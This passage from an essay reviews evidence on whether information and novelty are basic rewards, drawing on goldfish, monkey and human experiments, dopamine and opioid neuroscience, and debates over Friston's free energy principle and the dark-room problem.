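The researchers reasoned that if simple conditioning alone produced the preference, goldfish should have it too, because they learn by conditioning as birds and mammals do. The preference may therefore depend on something that evolved later. But the fish were indifferent between a signal that guaranteed food and one that meant an even chance, choosing the guarantee 46 per cent of the time. If they didn't find the good signal especially attractive, the good-news explanation wouldn't predict a preference either. Eight fish is also a small sample, though experiments of similar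 size found clear preferences in rats and starlings. The five-second wait may also have been too short for the fish to mind.

Still, an animal that finds food rewarding but does not value information it cannot use is the strongest kind of evidence against the evolutionary version of the hypothesis. If the goldfish result holds up in other fish, the taste for useless information probably evolved after the taste for food.

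Nagel cites experiments in which researchers dropped clams and plastic toys into octopuses' tanks. The octopuses touched the clams more when they were hungry, but explored the toys equally whether or not they were hungry. When Ajuwon and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had tested whether any invertebrate would give up a reward for information it could not use. The ancestors of octopuses and humans separated around 500 million years ago, so octopus curiosity may have evolved independently.

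### Pain for the result of a coin toss

People will give up winnings, pay small sums of money, exert physical effort or endure pain for information they cannot use, according to *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress*.

*When knowledge hurts* (Bode, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on pain in which forty people watched 96 coin tosses on a screen. Before each toss they saw two prizes but didn't know which side of the coin carried which prize. They could find out by accepting a hot probe on the forearm, at a temperature they had previously rated as low, moderate or high pain. They kept their winnings either way, and refusing the pain didn't make the task go any faster. Nobody expected to win more than 10 Australian dollars in total, so the average toss was worth about ten cents at most.

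People accepted the pain less often as it got worse, but they accepted even high pain in nearly half of the trials.

Every toss resolved 1 bit of uncertainty about which prize a participant had won. Yet participants were more willing to accept pain to learn the result when the two prizes were further apart, and also when the average prize was larger. Reducing uncertainty can't have been their only motive. A bigger gap gives the answer more effect on a person's winnings, and a bigger average makes the answer more likely to be pleasant. Scores on a curiosity questionnaire didn't predict who would accept pain for the information. Anxious people chose the information more often when the pain was low, which suggests that for some of them knowing was mainly a relief.

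People might choose information they cannot use just because they prefer to watch something happen. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* controlled for this by giving people a choice between two rows of five cards, which turned over one by one while they waited to learn whether they had won 20 cents. Only one row's colours revealed the result, but both rows were equally eventful. The design can therefore measure how much people will pay for the information itself, apart from any enjoyment of watching the cards turn over.

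The desire for good news matters in people too. In *Diverse motives for human curiosity*, Kobayashi, Ravaioli and colleagues (2019) gave participants prizes from two lotteries and let them look at only one before the end of the round. Some people tended to ask about the more uncertain prize, and others about the more valuable one. The second group may have wanted to enjoy a win in advance.

People also want to know what they missed, so the appeal of good news can't be the whole explanation. *Counterfactual curiosity* describes a card game in which four- and five-year-olds could use "X-ray glasses" to peek at the card they hadn't chosen. Three quarters of them peeked at least some of the time. They did so more often after a bad result, and whether they could replay the round made no difference. In another game, adults pumped up a balloon for points and lost the points if it burst. They gave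 something up to find out afterwards how far they could have gone, although they were likely to learn that they had stopped too soon.

### Magic tricks and snacks

All of these lotteries involve prizes. *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger* (Lau, Ozono and colleagues, 2020) instead directly compared food with information that had no connection to a prize.

In the first experiment, 32 people watched 45 short videos of magic tricks and looked at 45 pictures of food. They rated how much they wanted to know how each trick worked or to eat each food. A wheel of fortune then showed their chance of winning, which ranged from one in six to five in six, and they decided whether to gamble. If they won, they might get the secret or the snack after the session, but if they lost, they might get a longer electric shock. The researchers had set the shock at a level each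 person found uncomfortable but not painful, and kept the electrodes attached throughout. They never delivered the shocks for losing, but most of the participants they later asked had expected them.

The more curious people were about a magic trick, the more readily they took the risk. Their appetite for a food predicted their willingness to gamble for it about as strongly. A second experiment with 29 people ruled out that curiosity made them misjudge the odds. Food had the stronger effect in another 61 people, who did the task in a brain scanner with either magic tricks or trivia questions. The researchers suspect that the long preparation for the scan had made these people hungrier.

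The comparison is valuable because it puts curiosity and appetite on the same scale. But the participants had gone only about two hours without food, and they never had to choose between learning a secret and getting food.

### Shocks for want of anything better

People will also take shocks for much less than a magician's secret. In 2014 Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported that many people left alone with their thoughts for 15 minutes chose to give themselves an electric shock.

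This could show that people hate boredom more than they love information. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* reports four experiments, with 254 people, that reproduced the effect and examined why it happens. Participants could choose among four kinds of shock, including one of unpredictable strength. They showed no clear preference, and a large majority tried all four. Fewer people shocked themselves in an experiment that let them sample each strength beforehand. Many said in interviews that they had been curious. These results fit exploration well, but a few people gave themselves hundreds of shocks, and they must have been learning little by the end.

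Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan separated uncertainty from boredom more cleanly in 2016, in an experiment that Nagel recounts. They left people in a room with 30 pens. A red sticker on ten of the pens meant that clicking them would give a mildly painful shock, a green sticker on another ten meant that it wouldn't, and a yellow sticker on the last ten meant that it might. People clicked more yellow pens than red and green pens combined. Someone who only wanted variety could have alternated between red and green. Hsee and Ruan called the attraction of uncertainty the Pandora effect.

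The participants in these experiments did not give up much, because they had so little else to do. People may choose a mild shock when the room is empty but not when they have a magazine to read.

People are choosier about what they explore when they have several interesting things to do. In a 2021 experiment that Scientific American describes, nearly 400 people played four online games in which they had to work out which foods families of monsters liked. The rule was simple in one game, where tall monsters ate one food and short monsters another, and harder in two others. The fourth game was random, so nobody could learn it. Players kept track of how often they were right and how fast they were improving, and used both to decide what to play next. A 2024 study found that four-year-olds also use learning progress, along with novelty, to decide what to explore.

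A player who followed learning progress would move away from the random game. The people who accepted pain to see the result of a coin toss did nearly the opposite, since one toss teaches nothing about the next. Human curiosity apparently responds to both learning progress and random outcomes, so it shares some of the weakness of the artificial agent that gets stuck in front of television static.

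### Preferring not to know

People often turn down free information, which they would not do if information were always rewarding. *Information Avoidance* (2017), a review by Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, discusses people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder, who decline the genetic test for it, and investors who look at their portfolios less often when the market is down. Both groups are refusing information that could help them plan, so they must dislike the prospect of knowing more than they value the information.

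In *Valuation of knowledge and ignorance in mesolimbic reward circuitry*, Charpentier, Bromberg-Martin and Sharot (2018) found that people in the laboratory showed the same asymmetry as the pigeons. People were keener to learn the result of a lottery in advance when they were likely to gain money than when they were likely to lose it.

Refusing information is not always evidence against curiosity. People who avoid spoilers are only postponing the information so they can enjoy the story as it unfolds. Someone who declines a genetic test, by contrast, may hope never to learn the result.

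Animals both seek and avoid new things. Oudeyer and colleagues note that there is about as much evidence for fear of novelty as for love of it in rats, monkeys, infants and adults. One proposed explanation is that individuals learn from experience which kinds of new things tend to be good or bad.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that information is always rewarding, but that dread sometimes outweighs the reward. If so, curiosity is not always the strongest motive. This explanation may be right, since people do seek out some unpleasant information, such as disturbing pictures or the points they failed to win, perhaps because they don't dread information that foretells no harm to them. The alternative is that the reward from information depends on its content, in which case much of its value comes from the other things people care about, such as health and money.

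### Against hunger, thirst and fear

Curiosity sometimes persists despite hunger, pain or stress. Hungry rats sometimes explore before they eat, and in a 1925 study that Nagel cites, they did so even after 24 hours without food, when they found fresh bedding in their cage. Oudeyer and colleagues mention rats that, in certain contexts, chose novelty over food or drugs, or crossed an electrified grid to reach it. *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress* states its main result in its title, and that result is some evidence against Berlyne's view that curiosity needs calm, at least for curiosity about winnings.

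But the subjects usually give up only a little of the other good, or only delay it. The rats in the fresh bedding explored before they ate, and the food was still there when they finished. Blanchard's monkeys gave up at most a quarter of the water on offer. Lau's volunteers gambled less as the chance of a shock rose, and Bode's volunteers chose information less often as the probe got hotter.

People and animals will trade some food for information and some information for food, as they do with most things they want. The rate depends on how much of each they already have and on the kind of information. If curiosity always came first, they would choose information no matter how much food they had to give up. The starlings come closest to doing this, but theirs is also the case in which the birds may only have been looking for food.

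## What the brain does when new information arrives

Monkeys' and people's choices show that they want information, but not how the brain produces that desire or whether it uses the same machinery to produce the desire for food. Researchers have studied this in two ways. Some insert fine electrodes into an animal's brain and count how often single nerve cells fire, which is precise but covers few cells in few animals. Others scan people's brains to track blood oxygen, a rough guide to how active each region is. These scans cover the whole brain, but they can't distinguish neighbouring cells or identify the chemicals those cells release.

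### Noticing that something is new

Before a brain can pursue something new, it has to recognise it as new. Much of this recognition happens in the medial temporal lobes, on the inner side of the brain at about ear level, which include the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming memories. *Dopaminergic novelty detection and theta oscillations*, a 2026 review, describes a response to novelty that fades quickly with repetition, much like a reward based on visit counts, which shrinks with each visit.

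Novelty can hold an animal's attention even when it predicts no reward. Oudeyer and colleagues describe monkeys that saw unfamiliar patterns signalling that no reward was coming. The monkeys soon stopped licking in anticipation, so they had learned what the patterns meant, but they kept looking at the patterns for dozens more showings. A brain response to something new may therefore reflect attention rather than reward.

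### Cells that respond to water and to news about water

The best-known evidence that information is a reward comes from midbrain cells that release dopamine. These cells usually fire in a burst when an animal gets or learns of a better reward than it expected, and pause briefly when the reward is worse. They barely respond when the reward matches what the animal expected.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, recorded 47 dopamine neurons in two macaques. While waiting for either a large drink or a tiny one, the monkeys could look at one of two coloured targets. One target led to a shape that revealed the size of the drink, and the other led to a meaningless shape. Both monkeys strongly preferred the informative target. They still preferred early information even when a later signal always gave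 them time to prepare for the drink.

The cells responded as expected to news of a large or small drink. But they also fired more when the informative target appeared, before the monkey had learned anything about its drink. The difference was modest. In a random pair of trials, one informative and one uninformative, the average cell fired more on the informative one about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information and, in the other monkey, on the days when its preference was strongest.

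The researchers selected cells that responded to water. Their result shows that many such cells also respond to the promise of information, but it doesn't show what share of all dopamine cells do. The information was always about water, so the good-news explanation is still possible.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suggest that the response arises because an animal learns faster when early signals show what its actions will bring. A brain that learns this way should seek out such signals. Standard models of dopamine give these signals no value, and in one popular version the learner even avoids them. If the suggestion is right, monkeys came to value information because it helped their ancestors learn about food and water, so information is hardly the source of their other rewards.

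*A neural network for information seeking* (2019) describes more of the circuit in monkeys, in the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, and the basal ganglia, deeper inside it. The activity of some cells in these areas predicts when the animal will learn something about an uncertain reward. When the researchers disrupted this network with drugs, the monkeys became less motivated to seek information.

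*A neural mechanism for conserved value computations* (2024) found that people and monkeys trade information against other rewards in very similar ways. It traced the calculation to the lateral habenula, a small and very old structure that strongly inhibits dopamine cells. Fish have a habenula too, but the goldfish showed no preference for information they couldn't use. The habenula may therefore have taken on this role later in evolution, so its age doesn't show that curiosity is ancient.

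### A different route for novelty

The monkeys in these experiments wanted to know about their next drink. Curiosity about an object unrelated to drinks may work differently.

*Anticipation of novelty recruits reward system and hippocampus while promoting recollection* (2007) found that a cue predicting a new image raised activity in people's dopamine-rich midbrain more than a cue predicting a familiar one. These brain scans suggested that the reward system responds to the expectation of novelty. In *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking* (2022), Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues tested this in monkeys by recording individual neurons.

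Researchers showed four monkeys familiar patterns on a screen. Some patterns turned into one the monkey had never seen when it looked at them, while others turned into another familiar one. The monkeys got the same juice at the same time wherever they looked, yet they were quicker to look at the patterns that would turn into something new.

The researchers found that some cells in the zona incerta, a thin layer of tissue deep in the brain, anticipated novelty. Novelty increased firing in 22 of the 103 cells they recorded there, but in only 1 of 32 presumed dopamine cells. Many of those 32 cells responded normally to unexpected juice. Cells in the temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, predicted novelty earlier than those in the zona incerta and may have supplied the signal.

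Recordings show only that the cells' activity correlates with the behaviour, so the researchers also used a drug to silence part of the zona incerta in two of the monkeys. The monkeys largely lost their bias towards novelty when the pattern appeared on the side of the screen opposite the injection. The bias did not change significantly on the other side, so they probably hadn't become sleepy or lost interest in the task.

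This is strong evidence that a monkey can seek novelty without the usual dopamine signal for reward, but it does not rule out a role for dopamine in other cases. The researchers sampled only one of the midbrain's main groups of dopamine cells, and they point out that these cells do respond to new objects when the objects might bring a reward. *Reduction in the activity of VTA/SNc dopaminergic neurons underlies aging-related decline* also links a loss of novelty seeking in old age to weaker activity in dopamine cells. Moreover, a glance takes very little effort, and a monkey that had to give up juice to see a new pattern might well use its dopamine system to decide.

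These experiments suggest that the brain has at least two partly separate systems, one for finding out about uncertain rewards and one for seeing new things. The hypothesis treats "new and interesting information" as a single reward.

### The price of a clue

In *Common neural code for reward and information value*, Kobayashi and Hsu (2019) looked at whether the human brain values information and money in the same way. They scanned 37 people while they decided whether to play lotteries and whether to buy clues about them.

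Suppose a lottery is equally likely to win a player $9 or cost them $6. On average it is worth $1.50. A clue that always reveals the result would let the player take every win and decline every loss. This raises the average to $4.50, so the clue is worth $3. A weaker clue that is right five times in six is worth $1.75. If clues cost $2, a player who cares only about average winnings should buy the first and not the second.

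People followed this kind of reasoning fairly well, but they bought too many clues when the lottery was attractive. Kobayashi and Hsu could explain the extra purchases by assuming that people enjoy looking forward to a win. Adding a fixed bonus for any information, or a bonus for reducing uncertainty, did not improve their predictions. *The value of what's to come* also uses the pleasure of anticipation to explain why people like advance information, and links that pleasure to a brain network that includes the dopamine-rich midbrain. In both cases, much of the information's appeal came from the reward it was about.

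Kobayashi and Hsu then trained a computer program to estimate the value of a lottery from activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives a lot of dopamine. The same program predicted, better than chance, how much a person valued a clue, even after the researchers controlled for the lottery's value. The striatum therefore seems to represent the two kinds of value in a similar way.

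The clues were useful, so the experiment provides little evidence about idle curiosity. Each point in a scan also averages over a very large number of cells, and Kobayashi and Hsu acknowledge that separate groups of cells could produce the same pattern. Oudeyer and colleagues describe such separate groups in monkeys. Different cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, responded to the prospect of information and to the value of juice.

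Other brain-scan studies of people support this. *Independent and interacting value systems for reward and information* found that different parts of the prefrontal cortex tracked information and reward, and that the two signals combined in the striatum. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information* examined four reward regions while people considered whether information was worth having, and found that only the anterior cingulate cortex tracked its value. The brain may therefore calculate the two values separately and combine them when it has to choose.

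A shared pattern might not represent value. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* warns that experiments using only rewards can confuse how good something is with how much it stands out, because larger rewards also attract more attention. The same caution applies to dopamine, since Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2010), in *Dopamine in motivational control*, review evidence that some dopamine cells also respond to unpleasant or alerting events.

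### Waiting for the answer, and remembering it

Trivia questions come closer to everyday curiosity, since there is no prize. In *States of curiosity modulate hippocampus-dependent learning via the dopaminergic circuit*, Gruber, Gelman and Ranganath (2014) asked people to rate how much they wanted to know the answers to trivia questions. They then scanned the brains of 19 participants as each participant saw the questions again, waited 14 seconds after each one, and read the answer. During the wait, a photograph of an unrelated face appeared.

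The more curious people were, the more active their nucleus accumbens was when they saw the question. This part of the striatum responds reliably when people expect money or other rewards. The midbrain showed a similar but weaker effect. When the answers appeared, neither region responded more to the ones people had been curious about.

An earlier experiment by Min Jeong Kang and colleagues found a midbrain response to the answer, but only when people were curious and had guessed wrong. The two results are compatible if the response depends on surprise. Gruber and colleagues didn't ask for guesses and couldn't tell how satisfying people found each answer.

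People remembered more when they were curious. In a surprise test after the scan, they recalled 71 per cent of the answers they had been curious about and 54 per cent of the others. In a second group, tested a day later, the figures were 46 and 28 per cent. People may be most curious about subjects they already know something about, which would make the answers easier to remember. But they also recognised more of the faces they had seen while curious (42 per cent, against 38 per cent of the others, after a correction for false recognitions). The faces had nothing to do with the questions, so prior knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

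The four-point difference is small, but a follow-up, *Temporal proximity to the elicitation of curiosity is key for enhancing memory*, found that it depended on how soon the face appeared after the question aroused curiosity. Differences in alertness or in how pleasant people found the faces did not explain it.

Gruber and colleagues suspect that curiosity releases dopamine into the hippocampus, which helps the hippocampus store whatever comes next. In their study, people whose midbrain and hippocampus were more active before faces they later remembered tended to get a bigger memory benefit from curiosity. This is suggestive but weak evidence, because the correlation comes from 19 people and the scanner did not measure dopamine. *Neural responses to state curiosity in young children*, a 2026 study with main analyses fixed in advance, found no effect of curiosity on the nucleus accumbens or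 hippocampus while children were learning. Young children may differ from adults, or the adult effect may be less reliable than it looks.

The dopamine may not come from the usual reward cells either. *Hippocampal convergence during anticipatory midbrain activation promotes subsequent memory formation* cites work in mice suggesting that novelty improves memory mainly through the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of brainstem cells that also releases dopamine into the hippocampus. So better memory for something new doesn't show that the animal found it rewarding.

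### Do curious brains enjoy the answer?

In most of these experiments, the brain responded to the prospect of information. The monkeys' dopamine cells fired when the target appeared, before the information arrived, and people's reward regions responded to the question. This looks more like wanting than liking, and Kent Berridge's experiments on rats and mice show why the distinction matters.

Berridge judges how much an animal likes a taste by its facial expressions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. By this measure, the rats that had lost their dopamine still liked the sugar they no longer sought. Mice with unusually high dopamine went after a sweet reward more eagerly than normal mice, but their faces showed no extra enjoyment when they got it.

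Berridge's group increased liking with opioids, the family of chemicals that includes morphine and the brain's own endorphins. When they injected an opioid drug into a spot of about a cubic millimetre in a rat's nucleus accumbens, the rat licked its lips at sugar much more than usual. Injections into much of the surrounding tissue made rats eat more without making them like the food more.

A later experiment produced wanting without any liking in rats. Researchers activated cells in a rat's amygdala whenever it touched a rod that gave it an electric shock. The rats became attracted to the rod and kept going back to touch it. An animal can therefore work hard for something that hurts it, and a dopamine signal for information does not prove that the information is pleasant.

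Lip-licking can show that an animal likes a taste, but nobody has an equivalent sign for information. A monkey that learns it will get a large drink may look pleased, but an observer can't tell whether it likes knowing or the thought of the drink. People can report how they feel, but may struggle to separate the relief of no longer wondering from enjoyment of the answer.

### Opioids and rich images

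If interest does involve liking, opioids are the obvious candidate. Irving Biederman and Edward Vessel, who called humans "infovores", proposed in 2006 that the brain releases its own opioids when it interprets a rich image, and that this is why people enjoy looking at such images.

Their argument started from anatomy. Visual signals pass through a series of brain areas, from early ones that handle simple features such as edges to later ones that connect what a person sees with what they know. Opioid receptors are sparse in the early areas and become denser along the route. A view over a valley suggests many things to a viewer, so it should activate more cells in receptor-rich areas than a blank wall and produce more pleasure. When the person sees the view again, fewer cells respond, so less opioid is released and the person gets bored.

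Biederman and Vessel supported this with brain scans. Scenes that people preferred produced more activity in the parahippocampal cortex, one of the later areas, and both the activity and the preference declined with repeated viewing. This fits the proposal, but it also fits many others, because the scanner did not measure opioids. Opioid receptors have other functions too, so their presence in an area does not mean activity there feels good.

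A better test is to block the opioid receptors and see whether the pleasure disappears. In a 1979 experiment that Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka cite, Michael Fanselow gave the opioid blocker naloxone to rats that preferred electric shocks with a warning to shocks without one. The drug weakened their preference. But the warning may have been valuable because it let the rats' brains release opioids in time to dull the pain, so the result doesn't establish a direct link between opioids and the value of information.

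In 2017 Adiel Mallik and colleagues found that the opioid blocker naltrexone weakened both positive and negative emotional reactions to music, so it may dull emotion generally. In 2025 Vesa Putkinen and colleagues scanned women with a tracer that attaches to opioid receptors. Listening to their favourite music increased the tracer's binding in several reward areas, which suggests that the opioid system is involved. But if the brain had simply released more of its own opioids, they would have competed with the tracer for receptors and reduced the binding.

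Music isn't a good stand-in for information, since a familiar song can be more moving than a new one. Biederman and Vessel's proposal is plausible, but it still has only indirect evidence for its central step, that understanding something new releases opioids.

### Is interest less chemical than appetite?

Evidence from the brain indicates that interest is bodily, like the pleasures of "hormones and instinct" that the hypothesis contrasts it with. The dopamine cells that respond to water also respond to signs that information about the water is coming. If Biederman and Vessel are right about opioids, interest and these pleasures also share the chemistry of liking.

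The pleasures of tasting sugar and solving a good puzzle both work through chemicals that pass between nerve cells. Strictly speaking, neither is hormonal, because hormones are messengers that travel in the blood, though some hormones make food more attractive when the body is short of energy.

Drugs can also change curiosity. Berlyne's rats lost their preference for unfamiliar stimuli on methamphetamine, which raises dopamine. In 2014 Vincent Costa and colleagues gave monkeys another drug that makes dopamine last longer, and the monkeys chose new options more often. Extra dopamine therefore doesn't simply produce more curiosity, but the two results make it unlikely that any form of interest is independent of brain chemistry. The zona incerta is no exception, because its cells also communicate through chemicals.

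A defender could draw a better distinction, based on what triggers the reward. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that the value of food depends on biological properties such as its calories, while that of information depends on its meaning. This difference is real and may matter for an AI, which has beliefs to update but doesn't need food, though it doesn't make one reward deeper than the other.

### What shared circuits can prove

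Even if information activates the brain's most basic reward system, that doesn't show that information is a basic reward. The same reasoning would apply to water, which activates the same cells, and to money, which nobody thinks is the source of all other rewards.

The overlap has a more ordinary explanation. An animal that can either drink or explore has to compare the two, which is easier if its brain represents both values in a common form. We would expect shared circuits if information were one of several rewards the animal had to choose between.

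Recent reviews mostly describe novelty as one motivation among several. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) treats attraction to novelty as one of several mechanisms that keep animals from pursuing a single reward all the time. It argues that animals should find new things somewhat rewarding because exploring may lead them to an environment where their genes do better. *Seeking motivation and reward* lists novel stimuli alongside food, water and drugs. Monosov (2024), in *Curiosity*, treats the desire for novelty and information as influences on choice in addition to the value of physical rewards.

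The hypothesis would have better support if the reward from food depended on the brain's circuits for information, but not the other way round. Researchers could test this by silencing those circuits and measuring how hard an animal then works for familiar food. The zona incerta experiment did not include that test. Its monkeys lost their preference for novelty on one side of the screen, but the researchers saw no sign of a general loss of motivation. If all their other rewards came from novelty, one might have expected the monkeys to lose interest in the juice as well.

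## Whether other rewards can be reduced to information

The reward from food could still depend on information if eating is rewarding because of how it affects an animal's predictions. The best-developed theory of this kind, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, holds that living things act to keep surprise to a minimum, and that hunger, fear and curiosity all follow from that aim. If this is right, information underlies every reward. But the theory would be odd support for a hypothesis about *new* information, since new information is often surprising.

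### How free energy works

A creature has to guess what is causing its sensations. It does this with a model of the world, which in Friston's theory includes its learned beliefs and even the build of its body. Free energy measures how badly the guess and the model fit the sensations:

free energy = D[ q(causes) ‖ p(causes | sensations) ] − log₂ p(sensations)

Here q is what the creature currently believes and p is its model. The divergence, D, measures how far the creature's belief is from the best conclusion it could draw from its model. It has the same formula as information gain and is zero when the two match. The last term is the surprise of the sensations. Since the divergence is never negative, free energy is never less than surprise, so a creature that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low.

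Suppose a walker thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of a snake nearby and then hears a rattle. The chance of hearing a rattle is nine in ten if a snake is there and one in ten if not. The rattle carries 2.5 bits of surprise, and the walker should now think the chance of a snake is one in two. If the walker still believes it is one in ten, the free energy is 3 bits. Updating to one in two lowers the free energy to 2.5 bits. No belief can bring it lower, and the walker can hear fewer rattles only by going somewhere else.

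A creature can therefore reduce free energy by changing its beliefs or by acting, and Friston uses action to explain reward. On his theory, an animal eats because it expects to be well fed and an empty stomach contradicts that expectation. Van de Cruys (2017) explains in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind* that this reverses the usual order, in which an animal eats because food is rewarding. On Friston's theory, certain states are rewarding because the creature expects to be in them.

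### Why not sit in a dark room?

The usual objection is that a creature that only wanted to avoid surprise should stay in a dark, silent room. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the creature's model of the world. Animals that evolved to live in caves would not be surprised by the dark. A human expects food, warmth and company, and would soon find the room very surprising, even if little happened there.

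Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, turn this reply into a formula for choosing a plan:

value of a plan = −D[ outcomes the plan makes likely ‖ outcomes the creature expects ]

Suppose one creature expects to be fed 90 per cent of the time, and another expects to be hungry 90 per cent of the time. Each can stay in the room, where it will certainly go hungry, or forage, which succeeds four times in five. The better plan is the one with the smaller divergence:

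| Plan | Divergence if it expects to be fed | Divergence if it expects to be hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the room | 3.3 bits | 0.2 bits |
| Forage | 0.1 bits | 2.0 bits |

Both creatures follow the principle perfectly. The first forages and the second starves in the dark only because they started with different expectations, which Schwartenbeck and colleagues treat as goals that don't change with experience.

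In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone objected that this solution could let theorists explain anything. Hunger alone can't drive anyone out of the room, because it is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying there with eyes shut: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". To get the person out, the theory has to add a prediction that they won't stay. If theorists can add such predictions freely, they can also say that people dance because they predict they won't stand still, and give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds.

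Sun and Firestone compare this to an old dispute about behaviourism, which explained behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves with nobody to reward them, B. F. Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that reinforcement explains nothing if it can be applied this flexibly.

Friston had already accepted part of this charge. In the 2012 conversation he says that creatures suited to dark rooms can exist only if they can exist, and calls the tautology deliberate. He compares it to natural selection, in which the fit are those that survive. That may be a reasonable defence of a very general principle, but it doesn't help show that food is rewarding *because of* information, since the principle is equally compatible with creatures that care about food and creatures that don't.

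Friston defended the theory again, with Van de Cruys and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, a reply to Sun and Firestone. They say that creatures are born with optimistic expectations about their bodies, such as having enough glucose in the blood, and hold them with great confidence. Creatures acquire other expectations through habit or from parents and peers. On this account, a hunger striker refuses food because a social expectation has temporarily become stronger than a bodily one. The theory can be tested, they argue, because a creature's behaviour should follow once a scientist has specified its body, surroundings and starting expectations.

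In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone respond by imagining a more comfortable room, where a drip supplies nutrients and a thermostat keeps the temperature ideal. The room meets every bodily expectation, but most people would still want to leave. A defender can add that people also expect hikes and friends. But a feast is an optimistic prediction for one person and not for an ascetic because they desire different things, and the theory was supposed to do without desires.

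Others, including Seth, Millidge and colleagues in *Curious Inferences* (2020), answer that the person leaves in order to predict better later, since a creature that reduces its errors over the long term will naturally explore. This is a good explanation of why a young animal looks around, but a poor one of why people replay a favourite song or why a terminally ill patient finally takes an exciting trip (both Sun and Firestone's examples). Seth and colleagues value the principle mainly for the testable models it produces, and specific models may well succeed even if the principle doesn't explain everything.

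Even the theory's defenders assume that creatures are born expecting food and water. These expectations play the same role as the instincts that the hypothesis was meant to reduce to information.

### Two terms in one equation

The theory has a place for curiosity. Schwartenbeck and colleagues show that a plan's value has two parts, how desirable its outcomes are and how varied they are. A creature goes for one outcome when it is much better than the others, but tries them all when they are about equally good. The researchers suggest that this is why people like variety more in chocolate bars than in cars.

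Variety isn't the same as learning, however. A creature with no preferences would keep visiting every outcome equally often, including those it already understood, much like the simulated agents that counted their visits. A later version of the formula, which *Generative models, linguistic communication and active inference* sets out, rewards learning directly:

value of a plan = expected information gain + expected value of log₂ p(outcome)

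Here p(outcome) is how strongly the creature expects, and so prefers, each outcome. The creature that expects to be fed nine times as often as hungry would choose certain hunger over a certain meal only if it expected to learn more than 3.2 bits by doing so. This fits the way monkeys and people trade food or comfort for information.

Information gain appears in only one of the two terms, although both come from a single quantity, which a defender could call the common root of the two rewards. Someone also has to specify the creature's preferences before it can calculate anything. If those preferences were all equal, the creature would care only about learning and would have no more reason to eat than to starve.

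The formula also doesn't account for pleasure. In *The feeling of grip*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2017) give the example of a mouse that explores a maze because it doesn't know where the rewards and dangers are. They accept that exploring reduces the mouse's uncertainty, but point out that this doesn't explain why exploring and playing should feel good.

### Pleasure as falling error

Their answer builds on a proposal about what good feeling is. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define valence, the positive or negative character of an emotion, by how fast free energy is falling:

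valence = −dF/dt

F is free energy and t is time. A creature feels good while its free energy falls, bad while it rises and neutral while it stays the same, whether the level is high or low. This closely resembles learning progress, but it is meant to cover all feelings, not only interest.

Joffily and Coricelli also use the change in this rate to distinguish emotions. Free energy produces hope when it falls faster and faster, and happiness when it falls more and more slowly. It produces fear when it rises faster and faster, and unhappiness when it rises more and more slowly. Relief comes when a rise turns into a fall, and disappointment when a fall turns into a rise.

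They tested a practical use for such a signal by simulating agents that learned how often a slot machine paid out. The odds were even for 100 plays, then switched between 90 and 10 per cent every 20 plays, and then were even again. An agent that ignored valence settled on an estimate of 50 per cent and missed the switches. An agent that learned faster when its valence was negative followed them closely, and did about as well as an agent with a more complicated model that explicitly estimated how changeable the machine was. This shows that a signal of rising or falling error is useful to a learner, which is one reason it might have evolved, but not that the signal feels like anything.

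Van de Cruys adds that creatures come to expect a certain rate of progress in reducing prediction errors, and feel strongly only when they do better or worse than that. People reduce prediction errors with every step they take along a street, but they rarely feel elated. A baby enjoys peekaboo until it has fully learned that faces come back. The fun of a joke comes from suddenly understanding it, much as in Schmidhuber's theory, but for Van de Cruys the gain also has to be faster than the listener expected.

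Some experimental evidence supports the idea. In one kind of task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. The conflict is mildly unpleasant, but a study by Nathalie Schouppe and colleagues, which Van de Cruys cites, found that people felt more positive after solving these conflicting items than after easy ones. Van de Cruys calls this evidence only suggestive, because it is hard to know what participants were predicting.

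One patient had epileptic seizures that brought intense bliss, and compared them to a continuous series of "a-ha" moments in which everything seemed certain. Van de Cruys takes this as a sign that certainty is important in bliss. The case also suggests that people can feel the pleasure of understanding without having understood anything, so the pleasure must depend on a signal in the brain that normally accompanies learning.

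The theory is most convincing for puzzles, jokes and music. It can explain the reward of food only by treating hunger as a prediction error, and hunger is an error only because of an inborn expectation of being fed.

### Curiosity as a tool of survival

The opposite view is that curiosity is an instinct that exists because it helped animals survive and breed. Curiosity can spread even though it is dangerous. Ribbonfarm's *The Dead-Curious Cat and the Joyless Immortal* describes a hypothetical gene for curiosity that kills some cats and makes others lucky. The gene spreads if the luck outweighs the deaths. According to the essay, there is probably no such single gene, but the reasoning applies equally to many genes with small effects.

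Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, applied this reasoning in simulations. They separated fitness, which measures how successful a creature's life is, from reward, which is the only thing the creature learns from. They then let a simulated creature live and learn with each of many reward functions, and looked for the one that led to the highest fitness.

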